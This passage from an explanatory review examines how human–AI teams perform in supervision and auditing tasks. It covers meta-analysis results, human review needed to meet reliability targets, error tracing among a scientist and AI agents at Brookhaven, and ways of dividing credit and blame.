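| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the teams did worse than the better of the two working alone. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor prediction for any particular team. Whether the person or the AI was better alone is a much more useful guide. This also fits the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, where people were worse than the AI at judging hotel reviews but better at classifying birds.

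Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. The results of Bartlett and McCarley suggest a simpler explanation, that people give the AI's advice too little weight. Because the person made the final decision in over 95% of the combinations, this would reduce performance only a little when the person is the better member and a lot when the AI is. Both explanations could be true, and the averages can't distinguish between them.

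The type of task also mattered. Teams showed a loss when they had to choose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), but not when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (+0.19, with an interval that includes zero). Most fault management involves choosing, so the loss is the more relevant result. However, only three of the experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, as supervisory control normally does. Their average was positive (+0.22), but far too uncertain to rely on.

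The AI systems in these experiments were also much weaker than those of 2026. If AI now outperforms people on more tasks, more teams will do worse than the AI alone, unless people have also become better at using it.

Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical study had one session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the original analysis included conditions with such feedback.

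When Berger and colleagues reanalysed the data, the average was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, although both estimates were compatible with zero. When the AI explained its answers, the averages were further apart, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. This makes sense, because a person who never learns the right answer can't find out which explanations to trust. But the +0.30 average comes from only 24 results and is also compatible with zero, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random.

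Feedback alone is not enough. Bartlett and McCarley's participants received feedback after every image and still underused the aid. However, the aid gave no reasons, so participants could not learn which kinds of images it tended to get wrong.

### How much human work does a target require?

A team can be worthwhile even if it is less accurate than its better member, because it may need far less human work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI systems by how much human review each needs to reach the same reliability.

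They tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. In one type of audit, for example, the AI had to determine whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gave a verdict and stated how confident it was. The team's rule was to accept verdicts above a certain confidence and send the rest to a human reviewer. If the AI's verdict is accepted in a share c of cases, a share s of those verdicts are correct, and reviewers resolve a share h of the others correctly, the team's reliability is

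R = cs + (1 − c)h.

The researchers used half of the cases to choose each system's confidence threshold and the other half to test it. The target was 76%, and a system passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval reached that level. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone but needed different amounts of review:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
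|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a reviewer | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of the accepted verdicts | About 78% | About 84% |
| Estimated reliability of the team | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate that still meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The difference arises because Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence distinguished its correct verdicts from its wrong ones better than GPT-5.4's did. When a correct verdict was paired at random with a wrong one, the correct verdict had the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Claude Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, counting ties as half. Measuring accuracy alone would not have shown this.

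The exact amounts of review are less dependable than they appear, because a threshold can only fall between confidence values that a system uses, and some teams therefore had to overshoot the reliability target. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether its answers were correct. Yet Qwen needed review for 61.9% of cases and MiniMax for 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold gave far more reliability than the target required. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

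A bigger weakness is that no human reviewed any cases. The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, whichever cases they received. But a record that leaves an AI unsure may also be hard for a clinician, just as faults that automation misses may be hard for an operator. If reviewers were right only 75% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 would still meet the target with its threshold, but GPT-5.4 would not. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) even assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. Such calculations are useful for planning, but they don't measure a real team's performance.

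The 90% assumption also means that sending every case to a reviewer would give 90% reliability. The two teams are about 4 to 7 points less reliable, but they avoid 60% to 70% of the reviewing. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious a wrong audit is, which none of the three baselines includes.

### Counting who caught each error

Overall scores don't show how the members of a team catch one another's mistakes. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) tried to trace this in three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory, over more than 50 hours. One scientist supervised a team of AI agents that used a powerful X-ray source to map thin films of tiny particles. A lead agent passed on the scientist's instructions, and specialist agents ran the instrument, analysed the measurements, chose where to measure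 next and displayed the results.

After the experiments, AI models went through all the messages. For each correction, they identified who had introduced the error, who had caught it and who had fixed it.

The lead agent introduced 45–61% of the errors, depending on the experiment, and caught 41–48%, including many of its own. The scientist caught other participants' errors in 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections in the three experiments, but made only one fix across all three. The scientist also introduced some errors, such as giving the wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten, and the lead agent caught both.

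In one case, the scientist wanted measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart. The lead agent checked the setting and confirmed it. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the points were still on a 0.05 mm grid, and a specialist agent found and corrected the fault in the program. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the scientist noticed results that made no physical sense. Complementary checking of this kind could make h higher than a person's overall detection rate.

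Two or more participants were involved in 59–68% of corrections. This figure may overstate cooperation, because whoever introduced the error counts as a participant even if another agent caught and fixed it alone.

The shares of errors caught are not detection rates either, because nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed. Each participant's share also depends on how many mistakes the others make. In the second experiment, the lead agent had less room for its earlier conversation, which the software had to condense 21 times. In 42% of all corrections in that experiment, a specialist caught another participant's error, often a wrong statement by the lead agent about the specialist's own program. The scientist's share fell to 8%, but not necessarily because the scientist had become less observant.

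Luthra and colleagues had two AI models from another company and a human annotator check the tracing. The models confirmed 79–94% of the chains of events they examined, and the annotator confirmed 62–86%. Most corrections still involved several participants when the researchers counted only chains that both models had confirmed. But the experiments included only one scientist and didn't test the scientist or the agents working alone, so they can't show whether this team was better than either would have been.

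### Why credit cannot always be divided

Even complete data may not show how much of a team's success is due to the person and how much to the automation. Suppose the automation alone detects 95% of faults, the person alone 80% and the team 99%. Adding the person to the automation gains 4 percentage points, and adding the automation to the person gains 19. The other 76 points are faults that either could have detected alone, so there is no reason in the data to credit one rather than the other.

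One convention, the Shapley value, averages what each member adds when joining the team first and when joining second. It gives the automation 57 points and the person 42. The method splits the shared 76 points equally, so the two values add up to 99. This may be a fair way to divide a reward, but it doesn't predict what would happen if either member left.

Credit is just as hard to divide when a success needs both members. In the case of the 0.01 mm setting, the scientist noticed the problem and the agent fixed it. If the correction would have failed with either one missing, each could be given full credit for it.

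Team members also change each other's behaviour. If an operator's h falls from 80% to 40% because the automation is so reliable that checking it seems pointless, the team misses two more faults in every 100. An experimenter can measure the effect of changing the display, the workload or the alarm threshold, which is usually more useful than deciding whether the operator or the automation was responsible for the misses.

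Blame for failures also depends on definitions, even in teams without people. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 88 of these runs, people had already marked the decisive mistake, the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Wang and colleagues instead looked for the earliest step that led to the failure, and in 37 of the 88 runs they placed it before the decisive mistake. If one agent makes a false assumption at the start and another later fails to correct it, which agent gets the blame may depend on the definition.

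In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error beforehand, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. Every agent that had seen the evidence could share the blame. No agent was at fault in some other failures. In 26 runs from a larger set from the same source, a content filter shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human labelers blamed a different agent for most of these failures.
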